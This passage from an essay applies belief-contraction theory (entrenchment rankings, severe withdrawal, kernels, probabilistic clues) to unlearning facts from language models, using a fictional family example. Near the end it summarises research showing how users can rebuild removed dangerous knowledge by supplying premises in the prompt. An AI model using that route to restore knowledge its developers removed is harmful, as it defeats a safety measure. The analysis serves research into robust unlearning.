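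The table provides such an argument for unlearning. If the request concerns only Camila's child, the model has to forget the marriage. If the request about the uncle is added, the model has to forget B, which makes the marriage harmless, so a developer who wants to lose as little as possible should keep it.

Their method does have an advantage when a removed fact might return. In one of their examples, a person believes that Alfred and Barry are both guilty, and would have no view about either man if they stopped believing that both are. Giving up only the belief about Barry also removes the belief about Alfred, but leaves "if Barry is guilty, so is Alfred". If the person later learns that Barry is guilty, the belief about Alfred comes back. Giving up both beliefs as a package also removes this conditional. So whether a fact is on the forget list or only disappears along with another fact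 can affect whether it returns later.

How the list divides its content also matters. Chandler and Booth repeat a point from Fuhrmann and Hansson about someone who believes p but not q. Contracting by the single statement "p and q" changes nothing, because the person never believed it. Contracting by the list "p and q; p" removes p, although the two requests have the same logical consequences. So a developer who wants a whole passage gone has to list its separate facts, or removing a single detail could satisfy the request.

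Erasure requests also arrive over time, but almost all earlier work on package contraction covered only a single round. To allow for further rounds, Chandler and Booth combine the rankings of possible worlds that the separate contractions produce. At each step, their preferred procedure takes the most plausible remaining worlds from each ranking and places them together on the next level of a new ranking. The next change is based on this new ranking.

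When the request about Wyatt's uncle arrives after the one about Camila's child, a developer who has kept the original model can instead go back to the original facts and find a minimal cut for both targets. That would restore the marriage, but the old and new versions would have removed different facts. The old version still contains B and the new one contains A, so the developer would have to withdraw the old version before releasing the new one. Even then, anyone who had already learned from the old version who Wyatt's father is could still work out that his mother is Camila.

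## Which supporting belief to sacrifice

A developer who wants to remove the same facts from every version of a model needs a fixed rule for choosing which facts to give up. AGM theory ranks beliefs by entrenchment, which Gärdenfors and Makinson made precise in 1988. If a person who had to give up either p or q would keep q, then q is more entrenched than p. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more entrenched belief is the one more useful in inquiry or deliberation. A law of nature explains much more than a single observation, so someone who can't keep both should generally keep the law.

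### Five postulates for a ranking

The notation p ≤ q means that p is at most as entrenched as q, and p < q means that p is less entrenched than q. Gärdenfors proposed five conditions on such a ranking.

| Postulate | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r | The ranking is consistent from pair to pair. |
| Dominance | If p implies q, then p ≤ q | A belief never outranks its own consequences. |
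| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ p∧q or q ≤ p∧q | A conjunction ranks at least as high as one of its parts. |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, then p ∉ K exactly when p ≤ q for every q | Whatever the person doesn't believe ranks lowest. |
| Maximality | If q ≤ p for every q, then p ∈ Cn(∅) | Only logical truths rank highest. |

Dominance holds because nobody can give up q and keep a belief that implies it. Conjunctiveness holds because giving up either part is enough to stop believing "p and q". Together they make a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part.

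The first three postulates also imply that any two beliefs are comparable. The conjunction p∧q ranks no higher than either p or q, and at least one of the two ranks no higher than p∧q, so that one also ranks no higher than the other. This requirement is demanding, because a person would need a view on whether the capital of France is more or less entrenched than the name of Wyatt's father. Lindström and Rabinowicz relax a related part of the theory by allowing several equally reasonable outcomes for the same change of belief.

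### From the ranking to a contraction

The ranking determines what survives when a person gives up p:

q ∈ K÷p if and only if q ∈ K and either p < p∨q or p ∈ Cn(∅).

The last clause covers logical truths, which nobody can give up. The main clause looks odd because one would expect it to compare p and q. Rott and Pagnucco (1997), in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*, find the original argument for it hard to understand and point out that the argument relies on Recovery.

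With Recovery in place, though, two steps explain it. First, p is logically equivalent to the conjunction of p and p∨q, so giving up p means giving up at least one of them, and p∨q survives exactly when it is more entrenched than p. Second, an AGM contraction by p always keeps p→q. If p∨q also survives, the two together imply q. Conversely, q implies p∨q, so q survives exactly when p∨q does.

The smaller Flores case is an example of the rule. Again, a is the belief that Wyatt's father is Xavier, b is the target, that Camila's child is Wyatt, and a→b is the family rule. Suppose a person is surest of a→b, less sure of b and least sure of a. We grade these beliefs 3, 2 and 1, and logical truths 4.

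The postulates then fix every other grade. For instance, b is equivalent to the conjunction of a∨b and a→b. The conjunction has grade 2 and a→b has grade 3, so a∨b must have grade 2. Similarly, a is equivalent to the conjunction of a∨b and b→a, so b→a must have grade 1.

| Belief | Its grade | Grade of "b or this belief" | After giving up b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a→b | 3 | 3 | Kept |
| b | 2 | 2 | Lost |
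| a∨b | 2 | 2 | Lost |
| a | 1 | 2 | Lost |
| a∧b | 1 | 2 | Lost |
| a↔b | 1 | 3 | Kept |
| b→a | 1 | 4 | Kept |

A belief stays if its value in the third column is greater than 2, the grade of b. The person keeps the family rule and forgets who Wyatt's father is. They also keep b→a, even though it has the lowest grade, because "b, or if b then a" is a logical truth.

The table also helps explain the case in which Rott found that the standard method keeps a less entrenched belief and drops a more entrenched one. In that case, the person is surest of a∨b (grade 3), less sure of a→b (2) and least sure of a (1), which gives b grade 2. The method keeps the belief about the father (a) because a∨b has a higher grade than b. It drops the rule (a→b) because "b or a→b" is equivalent to a→b, which has the same grade as b. The choice between a and a→b therefore depends on how a∨b compares with a→b,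 not on the grade of a.

Contractions based on entrenchment rankings are exactly the transitively relational partial meet contractions, which choose the top remainders in a fixed ranking and satisfy all eight AGM postulates. Entrenchment therefore adds no new kind of contraction. You can also reconstruct the whole ranking by observing how someone gives up enough conjunctions. In *Extending AGM Contraction to Arbitrary Logics*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues state that p is no more entrenched than q (p ≤ q) if contracting by "p and q" removes p, or if the conjunction is a logical truth.

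### Severe withdrawal

Rott and Pagnucco prefer the comparison one would have expected. Severe withdrawal compares p with q directly:

q ∈ K÷p if and only if q ∈ K and either p < q or p ∈ Cn(∅).

The two methods treat the same rankings differently:

| Ranking | The standard rule keeps | Severe withdrawal keeps |
|---|---|---|
| a→b at 3, b at 2, a at 1 | a→b and b→a | a→b |
| a∨b at 3, a→b and b at 2, a at 1 | a, with a∨b and b→a | a∨b |

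In the first row, severe withdrawal lets the person keep the family rule without its converse, which is the natural result that Recovery excludes. If they later relearn that Camila's child is Wyatt, they do not regain his father's name. In the second row, the person loses both supporting beliefs, so they no longer keep a less entrenched belief while losing a more entrenched one.

Rott and Pagnucco motivate severe withdrawal with a principle of indifference, that "objects held in equal regard should be treated equally", and a second principle that objects held in higher regard should be treated better. AGM theory partly respects indifference, since it keeps only what tied remainders share, but it applies the principle only to worlds in which the target is false. In the first ranking, the most plausible alternative to the person's beliefs is that Wyatt is Camila's child by another man, and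 the next is that neither Camila nor Xavier is his parent. The standard method admits the second world and skips the first, though the person finds the first more plausible. Severe withdrawal admits every world at least as plausible as the nearest one in which the target is false. Rott and Pagnucco see no reason why giving up b should change how plausible the person finds the other worlds.

Severe withdrawal never keeps more beliefs than the matching AGM contraction. If the person then accepts that b is false, both methods lead to the same beliefs, so the choice between them hardly matters to a theory of revision. It does matter for unlearning, which removes b without going on to accept that b is false.

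### The car and *The Tempest*

The cost is *Expulsiveness*, the property that keeps the beliefs about the parked car and Shakespeare from each surviving the loss of the other. If neither p nor q is a logical truth, then

p ∉ K÷q or q ∉ K÷p.

Under severe withdrawal, a belief survives the removal of another only if it ranks higher. The beliefs about Shakespeare and the car can't each outrank the other, so removing at least one of them also removes the other. If they rank equally, removing either one removes both.

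The standard rule avoids this by using the disjunction of the two beliefs. "My car is outside or Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*" is false only if the person is wrong about two unconnected things, so it can outrank both of its parts, and then each belief survives the loss of the other. Rott and Pagnucco concede that Expulsiveness is undesirable but call it a "bitter pill" that they have to swallow to keep their principles. *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2016) reports that Lindström and Rabinowicz took AGM contraction and severe withdrawal as two extremes and argued that any reasonable contraction lies between them.

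This unwelcome result is harder to avoid for a model's facts than it seems. Triples like those of Wu and colleagues contain no "or", so p∨q isn't available for comparison. Zhuang and colleagues designed a version of the standard rule for such languages, which keeps q if any available sentence that implies "p or q" outranks p. In a language that has only facts and "and", a sentence implies "p or q" only if it implies p or implies q. By Dominance, sentences that imply p can't outrank p, and those that imply q can't outrank q. The rule therefore keeps q only if q itself outranks p, which makes it equivalent to severe withdrawal.

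A similar method exists for belief bases. Mary-Anne Williams's *brutal contraction* keeps beliefs from the highest rank down, stopping before the level at which they would imply the target. Suppose the ranking, from the top, is Camila's marriage to Xavier, the capital of France, Wyatt's father, and the name of Xavier's brother. The first two facts do not imply that Camila's child is Wyatt, but adding the third does. Brutal contraction therefore removes the fact about Wyatt's father. It also removes the fact about Xavier's brother, which does not help imply the target but ranks lower. Garapa and colleagues prove that, when every group of beliefs has a highest and a lowest member, brutal contraction keeps exactly the part of the base that the corresponding severe withdrawal keeps.

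A developer can avoid the problem by using the ranking only to choose which belief each kernel must lose. The belief about Xavier's brother belongs to no kernel for the target, so it is kept despite its low rank. This gives up the idea that equally ranked beliefs deserve equal treatment everywhere, but that idea has little appeal when the beliefs are unrelated.

### Confidence, explanatory reach and harm

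Choosing which belief to remove from a model requires a substitute for the preference a person might be able to state, and the model's confidence in each fact is the easiest to measure. Wang and colleagues penalize removing a fact more heavily when the model's confidence in it is higher, so their method tends to spare the facts with the highest confidence.

Probabilities violate Conjunctiveness, so confidence is not the same as entrenchment, though it seems close and satisfies Transitivity and Dominance. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to the marriage and 0.9 to the claim about Wyatt's father, and the two are independent. Their conjunction has probability 0.81, which is lower than either, but Conjunctiveness requires it to rank level with one of them.

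This fault matters in practice because it can leave the target in place. Suppose the model infers that Camila's child is Wyatt only from these two facts, and also gives that conclusion probability 0.81. A developer who applies severe withdrawal keeps every fact that outranks the target, including the facts about the marriage and the father, which together imply it.

The standard rule fails in the same way. Suppose the probability is 0.85 that a and b are both true, 0.05 that only b is, 0.03 that only a is, and 0.07 that neither is. Then b has probability 0.90, a∨b has 0.93, and a→b, which is equivalent to "not a, or b", has 0.97. Both disjunctions outrank b, so the rule keeps both a and a→b, which together imply b. The postulates guarantee Success only for rankings that obey them, and a ranking by probability does not.

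Making the confidence figures more accurate doesn't help. Wang and colleagues adjusted their models' probabilities to match how often the answers were right. This cut the average mismatch for Qwen3.5-27B from 0.144 to 0.062, but a perfectly adjusted model would still give the conjunction 0.81.

Wang and colleagues instead score a whole chain of facts by the confidence of its least certain member. This satisfies Conjunctiveness, because the marriage and the father together score 0.9, the same as each does alone. To satisfy Dominance as well, the target must rank at 0.9 or higher, whatever probability the model reports for it, and severe withdrawal can then no longer keep both facts. The score is a poor estimate of truth, since ten independent facts at 0.9 still score 0.9 as a chain, though the chance that all ten are true is about 35%. It is usable for ranking removals because a chain fails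 as soon as one member is removed.

It is also unclear how to measure a model's confidence. Hase and colleagues point out that a model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer with probability 0.8, or by always giving that answer and adding that it is 80% sure. Nobody knows which a given model relies on, and training for conversation may shift it from one to the other. A developer could therefore get two different rankings of the same model's beliefs, depending on which measure they use.

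Explanatory reach is closer to what Gärdenfors had in mind. For a model, one could measure it by counting how many other facts a fact helps to derive. Camila and Xavier's marriage helps to identify the mother of each of his children, while the identity of Wyatt's father mainly helps to derive facts about Wyatt, so the model should retain the marriage.

Reach conflicts with Dominance, however. The general family rule has far more reach than its application to the Rosses, but it implies that application, so under Dominance it can't be more entrenched. A law can be more entrenched than observations it doesn't imply, but not more than its own instances. Reach has another drawback for unlearning, because a fact that helps derive many others is likely to support the next target too.

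The third candidate, the harm done by losing a fact, fits the theory best if it is defined carefully. Let the harm of removing a sentence be the smallest loss that would stop the model's facts from implying it. To stop implying "p and q", it is enough to stop implying one of them, so the harm of removing the conjunction is the lower of the two harms, as Conjunctiveness requires. Dominance holds because any removal that gets rid of a consequence of p also gets rid of p. Removing a sentence the facts don't imply does no harm, and no removal can get rid of a logical truth. All five postulates hold as long as losing any fact does some harm.

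For example, if losing the marriage has a harm score of 2 and losing the father has a score of 5, the target that they jointly imply has a score of 2. But to score a target, the developer must first find the least harmful set of supporting facts to remove, so the ranking records a choice the developer has already made. That choice depends on the scores of 2 and 5, which are judgements about what users need.

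### Can anyone specify the right change?

Even with such figures, Hase and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet say what a language model should believe after an edit. They list twelve problems, several of which concern entrenchment under other names. For example, someone who learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or that both come from somewhere else. Philosophers have proposed ways to judge which possible world is closest to the actual one, but none settles every case. Hase and colleagues note that a change of the form "it is not the case that X" is often consistent with many possible worlds. Unlearning always poses this problem, because it removes X without replacing it.

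The reasonable response also depends on background beliefs. Two people can see the same green apple and rationally draw different conclusions about whether all ravens are black if they disagree about how many objects they have yet to see. A surprising answer from an edited model may therefore be a mistake in updating or a sensible consequence of something else it believes, and Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that had checked which.

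Hase and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by using artificial data for which the right answer can be calculated. They generated 204 million tokens of text from Wikidata facts, in which some properties made others more likely. For instance, a person who had studied at an architecture school was more likely to be an architect. They trained an 83-million-parameter model on the text and calculated what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe given the same sentences and a requested edit. The model almost always learned the edited fact. But when a new place of study should have changed the person's most likely occupation, the model gave the right new occupation only 1% of the time. They acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

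The ideal reasoner is not a model of good unlearning either. It infers a person's occupation from where they studied and what other people who studied there do, so deleting every sentence about one architect's occupation would hardly change its estimate. This is correct Bayesian reasoning, since a deletion request is no evidence about anyone's job, but the architect who made the request gets only superficial unlearning.

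Wang and colleagues note that model editing involves tracing a changed fact forwards to its consequences, while deep unlearning involves tracing a fact backwards to its supports. The 1% result therefore doesn't measure how well a model can forget, but it does suggest that changing one fact in the weights won't make the model automatically adjust related facts, and that the developer has to choose each of those adjustments.

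Hase's later talk, *Beyond Retain and Forget Sets*, applies the argument to unlearning. It treats unlearning as the part of rational belief revision in which an agent with limited powers of reasoning lets go of an old belief. If a model has to forget who was prime minister of the United Kingdom in 2020, it is unclear whether it should also forget how many men have held the office or who the deputy was that year. Hase regards some such ripple effects as desirable but highly subjective, and concludes that lists of facts to forget and to retain are not enough. Entrenchment is one way to make the subjective judgments explicit, though they remain just as subjective.

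*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that editing a model's weights consistently damages its core abilities, and that a simple system which looks facts up in an external store does better. The store lists its entries explicitly, so a developer could attach grades to them. But it can't remove what the weights already contain, so it helps only with unlearning facts that were never in the training data.

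### Whose ranking governs

Entrenchment measures how useful a belief is to the person who holds it, which makes sense when that person also bears the loss of giving it up. When Camila asks a company to erase a fact, she has no stake in how useful the model's remaining beliefs are, and a loss of her privacy wouldn't harm the model.

AGM theory's success postulate requires the target to be removed however entrenched it is, so the ranking only determines which other beliefs are removed with it. Severe withdrawal removes every belief ranked no higher than the target, so the most firmly entrenched targets take the most other beliefs with them. The facts that people most want erased may well be firmly entrenched, because a fact that appears often in training is likely to be both held firmly and repeated readily by the model.

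Removing whichever fact the model is less confident of creates a subtler conflict. Suppose a model is 95% confident of Camila's marriage and 60% confident of who Wyatt's father is. This method removes the father and keeps the marriage, though removing either would be logically sufficient. But perhaps the marriage ended badly and is the fact Camila most wants removed. The model's confidence reflects how often and how clearly its training text stated the marriage. It is a poor measure of how much anyone would miss that fact, and it doesn't reflect how much Camila minds it.

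Hase and colleagues complain that model edits usually arrive as a prompt and answer, without a source or any context. Similarly, an erasure request that includes only a target leaves out which supporting facts the person also wants removed, and whether the request comes from Camila, a court or an impostor.

Hase and colleagues also ask whether a language model is more like an agent or a database. They suggest that if it is a database, the people who built it are to blame for any inconsistency in it. By the same reasoning, the developer is responsible for the choice of ranking and can't attribute it to the model's own preference.

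It seems best to let the person who makes the request decide which facts must go, and to let the developer choose which supporting facts to remove with them, based on an estimate of how useful each one is. Once the retained facts no longer imply the target, Camila has no further claim on whether the developer removed the fact about the marriage or the one about the father, unless one of them matters to her in its own right. In that case it should also be a target, and the developer should remove it however useful it is. The developer should therefore show her the supporting facts before choosing, at least where doing so would not reveal other people's secrets.

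The conflict is milder when developers remove dangerous knowledge. The general chemistry behind a hazardous procedure is useful to far more people than the specific steps, so developers who rank beliefs by usefulness would sacrifice the steps. The people who asked for the removal probably want that too.

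## Implied by what reasoning, and by whose

The target is gone only when the remaining facts no longer imply it, whichever facts a developer gives up. Contraction theory decides this with Cn, which includes every logical consequence of those remaining facts, however long the proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an unrealistic idealisation because it makes the believer "logically omniscient". For example, anyone who knew the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the basic principles of the whole numbers, would know all their theorems. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, calls that result absurd.

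Real believers fall far short of logical omniscience. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, describe ordinary people as logically competent but not omniscient, and *Resource bounded belief revision* (2001) outlines a theory for agents with limited memory and deductive power. Park and colleagues withdrew statements in conversation with language models and found that the models fall short too.

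### Commitment and performance

Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, distinguishes what people are committed to believing from what they actually believe. In his example, Jones believes that Bill is Joe's father and then learns that Joe is married to Sue. Jones is now committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, though he may not have worked it out. If he works it out later, his commitments don't change, but he fulfills them better. Poor memory, limited computing power or strong emotion can keep people from fulfilling their commitments, but Levi thinks they are obliged to try to do better.

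Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, explains that Levi's theory covers changes of commitment and leaves changes of performance to a separate study. Olsson objects that a theory of commitments would be empty if making a commitment did not help bring about the actual belief.

Suppose a model has learned the facts about the marriage and the father, which together imply that Camila's child is Wyatt, but never learned that conclusion directly. If the model never combines the two facts, its performance gives no sign that it believes the conclusion, and on that standard there is nothing to remove. But if its beliefs include everything it is committed to by implication, the conclusion is already in its belief set K, and a contraction has to remove enough from K that the conclusion no longer follows.

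A model hasn't undertaken to believe anything, so the idea of an obligation fits it badly. The set of commitments still matters to unlearning because it contains everything that anyone could work out from the retained facts by reasoning alone. Jones needed no new information to realise that Bill was Sue's father-in-law, and a model that started to combine its facts would need none to name Camila's child. Olsson's objection then becomes a practical question about how likely somebody is to draw the conclusion, which depends on who is reasoning.

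### From quick answers to every consequence

The weakest standard requires only that the model doesn't give the target when it answers without writing out any reasoning. Suppressing one sentence isn't enough to meet even this standard. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, found that lowering the probability of one answer tends to raise the probability of its paraphrases. After unlearning with NPO, a model no longer gave its original sentence about the language of a fictitious author's books, but it still answered that she mainly writes in English.

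A model can also meet this standard because it is bad at combining facts without writing out its reasoning. Models often know two facts but fail to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this failure as persistent, and in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) the ability to combine facts this way barely emerged even in the largest models tested, which had 8 billion parameters.

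A stricter standard lets the model reason in steps. If it writes down that Wyatt's father is Xavier, and then that Xavier is married to Camila, the conclusion is easy to reach. *critique of machine unlearning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that a model that can reason and knows two facts will trivially re-derive whatever they imply together.

An even stricter standard requires that no outsider can work out the target by asking the model for separate facts and combining the answers. The model's own weakness at reasoning offers no protection here, because the outsider does the reasoning. The outsider can also ask the model to reason in steps, so a removal that meets this standard meets the weaker ones too. Wu and colleagues' deep unlearning applies this standard with an outsider who uses a fixed list of rules.

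Under the strictest standard, that of contraction theory, the target must not follow logically from the retained knowledge. Suppose a model has memorised a public encryption key and a message encrypted with it. Under a typical scheme, only one original message fits both, so together with arithmetic they imply that message. To remove it, this standard would require the developer to delete the key or the encrypted text, even if no existing computer could decipher the message in a thousand years.

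That seems too strict for most purposes. The outsider standard fits Camila's case best, because she loses privacy when somebody learns the fact, whoever does the reasoning. But outsiders differ in how well they reason.

### Why a removal can stop being enough

Let Cnᵣ(F) be everything that a reasoner r can derive from a set of facts F. Suppose another reasoner, s, can derive at least as much from any set of facts. If a removal U keeps the target p from s, it also keeps it from r:

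if p ∉ Cnₛ(F \ U), then p ∉ Cnᵣ(F \ U).

The converse doesn't hold. As the reasoner improves, the smallest sufficient removal therefore stays the same or grows. To see it grow, take the earlier example with Wyatt's sister Zoe and add two statements about Camila's will, N and I:

- T: Camila's child is Wyatt.
- D: Wyatt's mother is Camila.
- A: Camila's husband is Xavier.
- B: Wyatt's father is Xavier.
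- S: Wyatt's sister is Zoe.
- M: Zoe's mother is Camila.
- N: If Wyatt weren't Camila's child, her will wouldn't mention him.
- I: Her will mentions him.

The target is T, and the rules are again D→T, A∧B→T and S∧M→D.

| What the reasoner can do | Kernels for T | Fewest statements to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a stored fact | {T} | 1 |
| Apply one rule | {T}, {D}, {A, B} | 3 |
| Apply several rules in a row | {T}, {D}, {A, B}, {S, M} | 4 |
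| Also reason from N and I | {T}, {D}, {A, B}, {S, M}, {N, I} | 5 |

After a developer removes T, D and A, someone who applies two rules in a row can still derive T from S and M, though someone who applies only one rule cannot.

The reasoner that applies one rule breaks one of the three conditions on Cn, that taking the consequences of the consequences adds nothing new. If it writes down its conclusions and reasons from them, it reaches new ones. This is why reasoning in steps makes a model so much stronger, even if each step is no better than before.

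The last row of the table uses *modus tollens*, the step from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p". A reasoner that only runs rules forwards can't take this step, but it could reach the same conclusion if the model had stored N as "if Camila's will mentions Wyatt, he is her child", which is logically equivalent. So for limited reasoners, whether the target follows can depend on how a retained belief is worded. The benchmark *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests unlearning against several named rules of inference, including *modus tollens* and the chaining of conditionals. Passing it shows only that the target can't be recovered using those rules.

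A removal that is adequate today can fail later without any change in what the model knows, because either the model or the people questioning it may become better at inferring the missing fact. The developer's next model may have the same gaps in its knowledge but combine the remaining facts by itself. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, and the people who question the model get better tools every year.

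A developer who claims that a target fact can no longer be inferred from what the model retains should specify who or what is doing the inferring. It also seems sensible to allow a larger margin for facts that stay sensitive, such as Camila being Wyatt's mother, than for a payment card number, which is useless once the card expires.

### Clues that make a target likely

So far the supporting facts have implied the target outright. Contraction theory deals with full beliefs, so it hardly covers weaker support. For Levi, someone who fully believes a claim rules out any serious possibility that it is false. Even a probability of 1 isn't enough, because a coin tossed until it lands heads has a probability of 1 of eventually doing so, yet the tosses might go on for ever. So a person could give up a full belief, as the Success postulate requires, and still consider it overwhelmingly likely, which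 would be little comfort to Camila.

Wei and colleagues offer a definition that covers such cases. They represent what a model knows as a graph, in which each link is a fact with a measure of the model's confidence in it. A *judge* is a function f that takes a graph G and a target e and scores how strongly the graph supports the target. If G is the graph of what the model retains after unlearning, the method has achieved *γ-knowledge unlearning* when

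f(G, e) ≤ γ.

The threshold γ is the maximum inferability the developer will tolerate. In practice, Wei and colleagues have a person or a strong language model judge inferability on a scale from 0 (the target can't be inferred) to 5 (the target is nearly certain).

The definition includes stricter and looser standards as special cases. If the graph contains only the target and the model's confidence in it, the definition reduces to the usual test of asking for the fact directly. If the judge outputs 1 when fixed rules derive the target and 0 otherwise, setting γ to 0 gives deep unlearning as Wu and colleagues define it. The score always depends on the judge's ability, so a model that passes with one judge can fail with a better one.

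Wei and colleagues instruct the judge to reason only from the graph. Otherwise, a judge who already knew that Paris is the capital of France could give even an empty graph the top score. But the judge can't avoid using some outside knowledge. In one of their examples, the target is that Paris is the capital, and the supporting facts are that Paris hosts the Élysée Palace and that the palace is the seat of the French government. To infer the target from these, the judge has to know that governments usually sit in capitals, which isn't in the graph and isn't always true. The Dutch government, for example, sits in The Hague, though the capital is Amsterdam. A real outsider can use any outside knowledge and may know a lot about the people involved, so the score can understate the risk.

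A calculation shows how clues add up in the earlier example of the chief executive. An outsider knows only that a certain person is one of a company's 100 senior staff, which gives a prior probability of 1% that this is the chief executive, or odds of 1 to 99. The model still describes the person as overseeing operations, attending board meetings and signing executive decisions. Suppose each of these three clues is ten times as probable if the person is the chief executive as if not. This number is the clue's *likelihood ratio*. If the clues are independent, both among chief executives and among the other staff, the outsider can multiply the odds by 10 for each one:

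1/99 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1000/99

Odds of 1000 to 99 are a probability of 1000/1099, or about 91%.

| Clues retained | Odds | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1000 to 99 | 91% |
| Two | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| One | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |

No set of these clues implies the target, so they contain no kernel (a minimal set that implies it). If the model never learned the target directly, then under the Vacuity postulate contraction changes nothing. Yet an outsider can be 91% sure from the clues who runs the company, so the developer has to remove some of them.

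The number of clues that must be removed depends on the threshold, γ. If the judge reports a probability and γ is 60%, removing any one clue is enough. If γ is 20%, two must be removed, and if it is 5%, all three. Below 1%, no removal works, because the outsider's starting guess doesn't come from the model.

Levi's distinction between commitment and performance extends to probabilities. In Levi's theory, a person has full beliefs and a *confirmational commitment*, a rule that determines which probability judgements go with each possible set of full beliefs. Someone who holds the three clues and follows the rule in the example is committed to a probability of about 91%, even if they have never calculated it. γ-knowledge unlearning limits that commitment, but uses the judge's way of weighing evidence instead of the person's.

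The choice is harder when clues differ in strength. Removing one clue with a likelihood ratio of 100 lowers the odds as much as removing two with ratios of 10. The developer wants to remove the least valuable set of clues whose ratios have a large enough product. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, which makes the task a form of the knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard.

Clues can also overlap. If the people who sign executive decisions are exactly the people who attend the board meetings, the two clues give the same information. The outsider should then count only one of them, which gives a probability of 50%, and deleting either one doesn't change that probability.

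Some retained facts are evidence against the target. Suppose the model also retains a news report that calls someone else the head of the company, and that such a report is ten times as probable if the person is *not* the chief executive. With all three independent clues and the report, the probability that the person is the chief executive is 50%. If the developer deletes the report along with other news about the company, that probability rises to 91%. This can't happen with Cn, since removing sentences never adds a consequence. When support is uncertain, deleting more can make the target easier to infer, so the developer has to check the result again after every deletion.

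### When the user supplies a premise

An outsider may also supply some of the facts. In the smaller Flores case, a is the belief that Wyatt's father is Xavier, b is the target, that Camila's child is Wyatt, and a→b is the family rule. Removing a and b but keeping the rule satisfies the Success postulate. If a user then mentions a, the model can infer b.

Contraction theory doesn't forbid this, because Success only restricts what the retained beliefs imply by themselves:

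b ∉ Cn(K÷b).

Removing a belief b from a belief set K leaves open what the remaining beliefs, K÷b, imply together with a new premise. By ordinary logic, adding a premise a to K÷b yields b exactly when K÷b contains a→b ("if a, then b").

To keep b from returning when a user supplies a premise e, one can contract by e→b instead of b. The result doesn't contain e→b, so learning e won't bring b back. It doesn't contain b either, because b implies e→b. The method fails only if e implies b by itself, because e→b is then a logical truth, which no contraction can remove. A user who supplies such a premise has already told the model the target.

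The protection is expensive, even in the small example:

| Premise the model must withstand | Contract K by | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Wyatt's father is Xavier (a) | a→b | Cn(a) |
| The family rule (a→b) | a∨b | Cn(a↔b) |
| Either of these, but not both | a→b and a∨b | Cn(b→a) |

The second row contracts by a∨b because a∨b is logically equivalent to (a→b)→b. In the first row, the model loses the rule but keeps the fact about the father. This doesn't help in practice, because everyone knows the rule and can supply it. In the last row, the model loses both supporting beliefs, as it would under full meet contraction by b. A user who supplies both premises can still derive the target, but none of the information then comes from the model.

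Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, apply a similar argument to dangerous knowledge. They divide knowledge into axioms, the smallest units, and theorems, which build on them. In their example, anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger from a model, the model still has the concepts of size, stripes and cats, some of which it needs to recognise zebras. A user can therefore use these concepts to define a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again, which Shumailov and colleagues call *ununlearning*.

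Better unlearning methods wouldn't help. The ideal they try to match is a model retrained from scratch without any text about tigers, and that model could use the definition just as well. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, though they expect filters to have limits too. For example, a refusal can help a malicious user by showing which recipes are dangerous.

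The developer in this example removed the definition, which is the only member of the kernel that any user can replace with a sentence. When outsiders can supply premises, a developer should prefer to remove a fact that is hard to find elsewhere, such as a rare measurement or an unpublished step in a procedure, if the model can do without it. The tiger example shows why the model may not be able to, since the other facts in the kernel also support things it should know.

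Shumailov and colleagues explicitly exclude unlearning for privacy. A user who tells the model that Camila's child is Wyatt learns nothing when the model repeats it. But the argument still applies to users who know only some of the facts. A neighbour who knows who Wyatt's father is, but not his mother, could learn who she is from a model that has retained only the fact that the two are married.

Other researchers want models to keep the ability to use removed facts when a user supplies them. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, call this ability *contextual utility*. They have in mind harmless but protected material, such as a chapter from a copyrighted book or personal records that the user has a right to discuss. They tested six unlearning methods on TOFU's fictitious authors by putting the forgotten information in the prompt and asking about it. All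 six methods made the models worse at answering. On the smaller of two models, Gemma-2B-IT, performance fell by 15.5% to 100%, and some answers were strings of nonsense.

Peng and colleagues added a term to the training loss that keeps the model's answers close to those of the original model when the prompt contains the forgotten information. With this term, the average score of three of the methods improved from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1 on Gemma-2B-IT, and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3-8B. When the prompt didn't contain the information, the models' scores on the forgotten facts changed by only about 2 to 3 percentage points on average.

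Contraction theory supports Peng and colleagues on this point. Expanding K÷p by p always gives a set that contains p, so a model that can't take in the fact when someone states it has lost an ability that the request didn't cover, rather than carried out a more thorough contraction. A user who sees the model produce nonsense about one person may also guess that the person is on the forget list.

The two groups disagree less than it seems. In the tests of Peng and colleagues, the prompt contains the whole answer, so the model only has to read it. In the tiger example, the danger is that the model combines the user's premise with facts it retained. A model could be good at reading answers from the prompt and still reveal nothing new, if its developer had removed the facts needed to complete the inference. But training a model to use supplied facts may also make it better at combining them with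 retained ones, which these tests don't measure.

Premises can also come from the developer's own system. Many models search documents or a store of earlier conversations and add what they find to the prompt. Xu and colleagues warn that such stores can keep or reintroduce information after the model has changed. If the weights contain Camila's marriage and a searchable file names Wyatt's father, the two facts form a kernel that neither source contains alone. The developer controls these files, unlike what a neighbour knows, and so can count them as part of the base and break the kernel by removing either fact.

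## Experiments on rebuilding removed facts

Suppose a model has lost the fact that Camila's child is Wyatt but kept her marriage and the name of Wyatt's father. One could make three different claims about the risk that remains:

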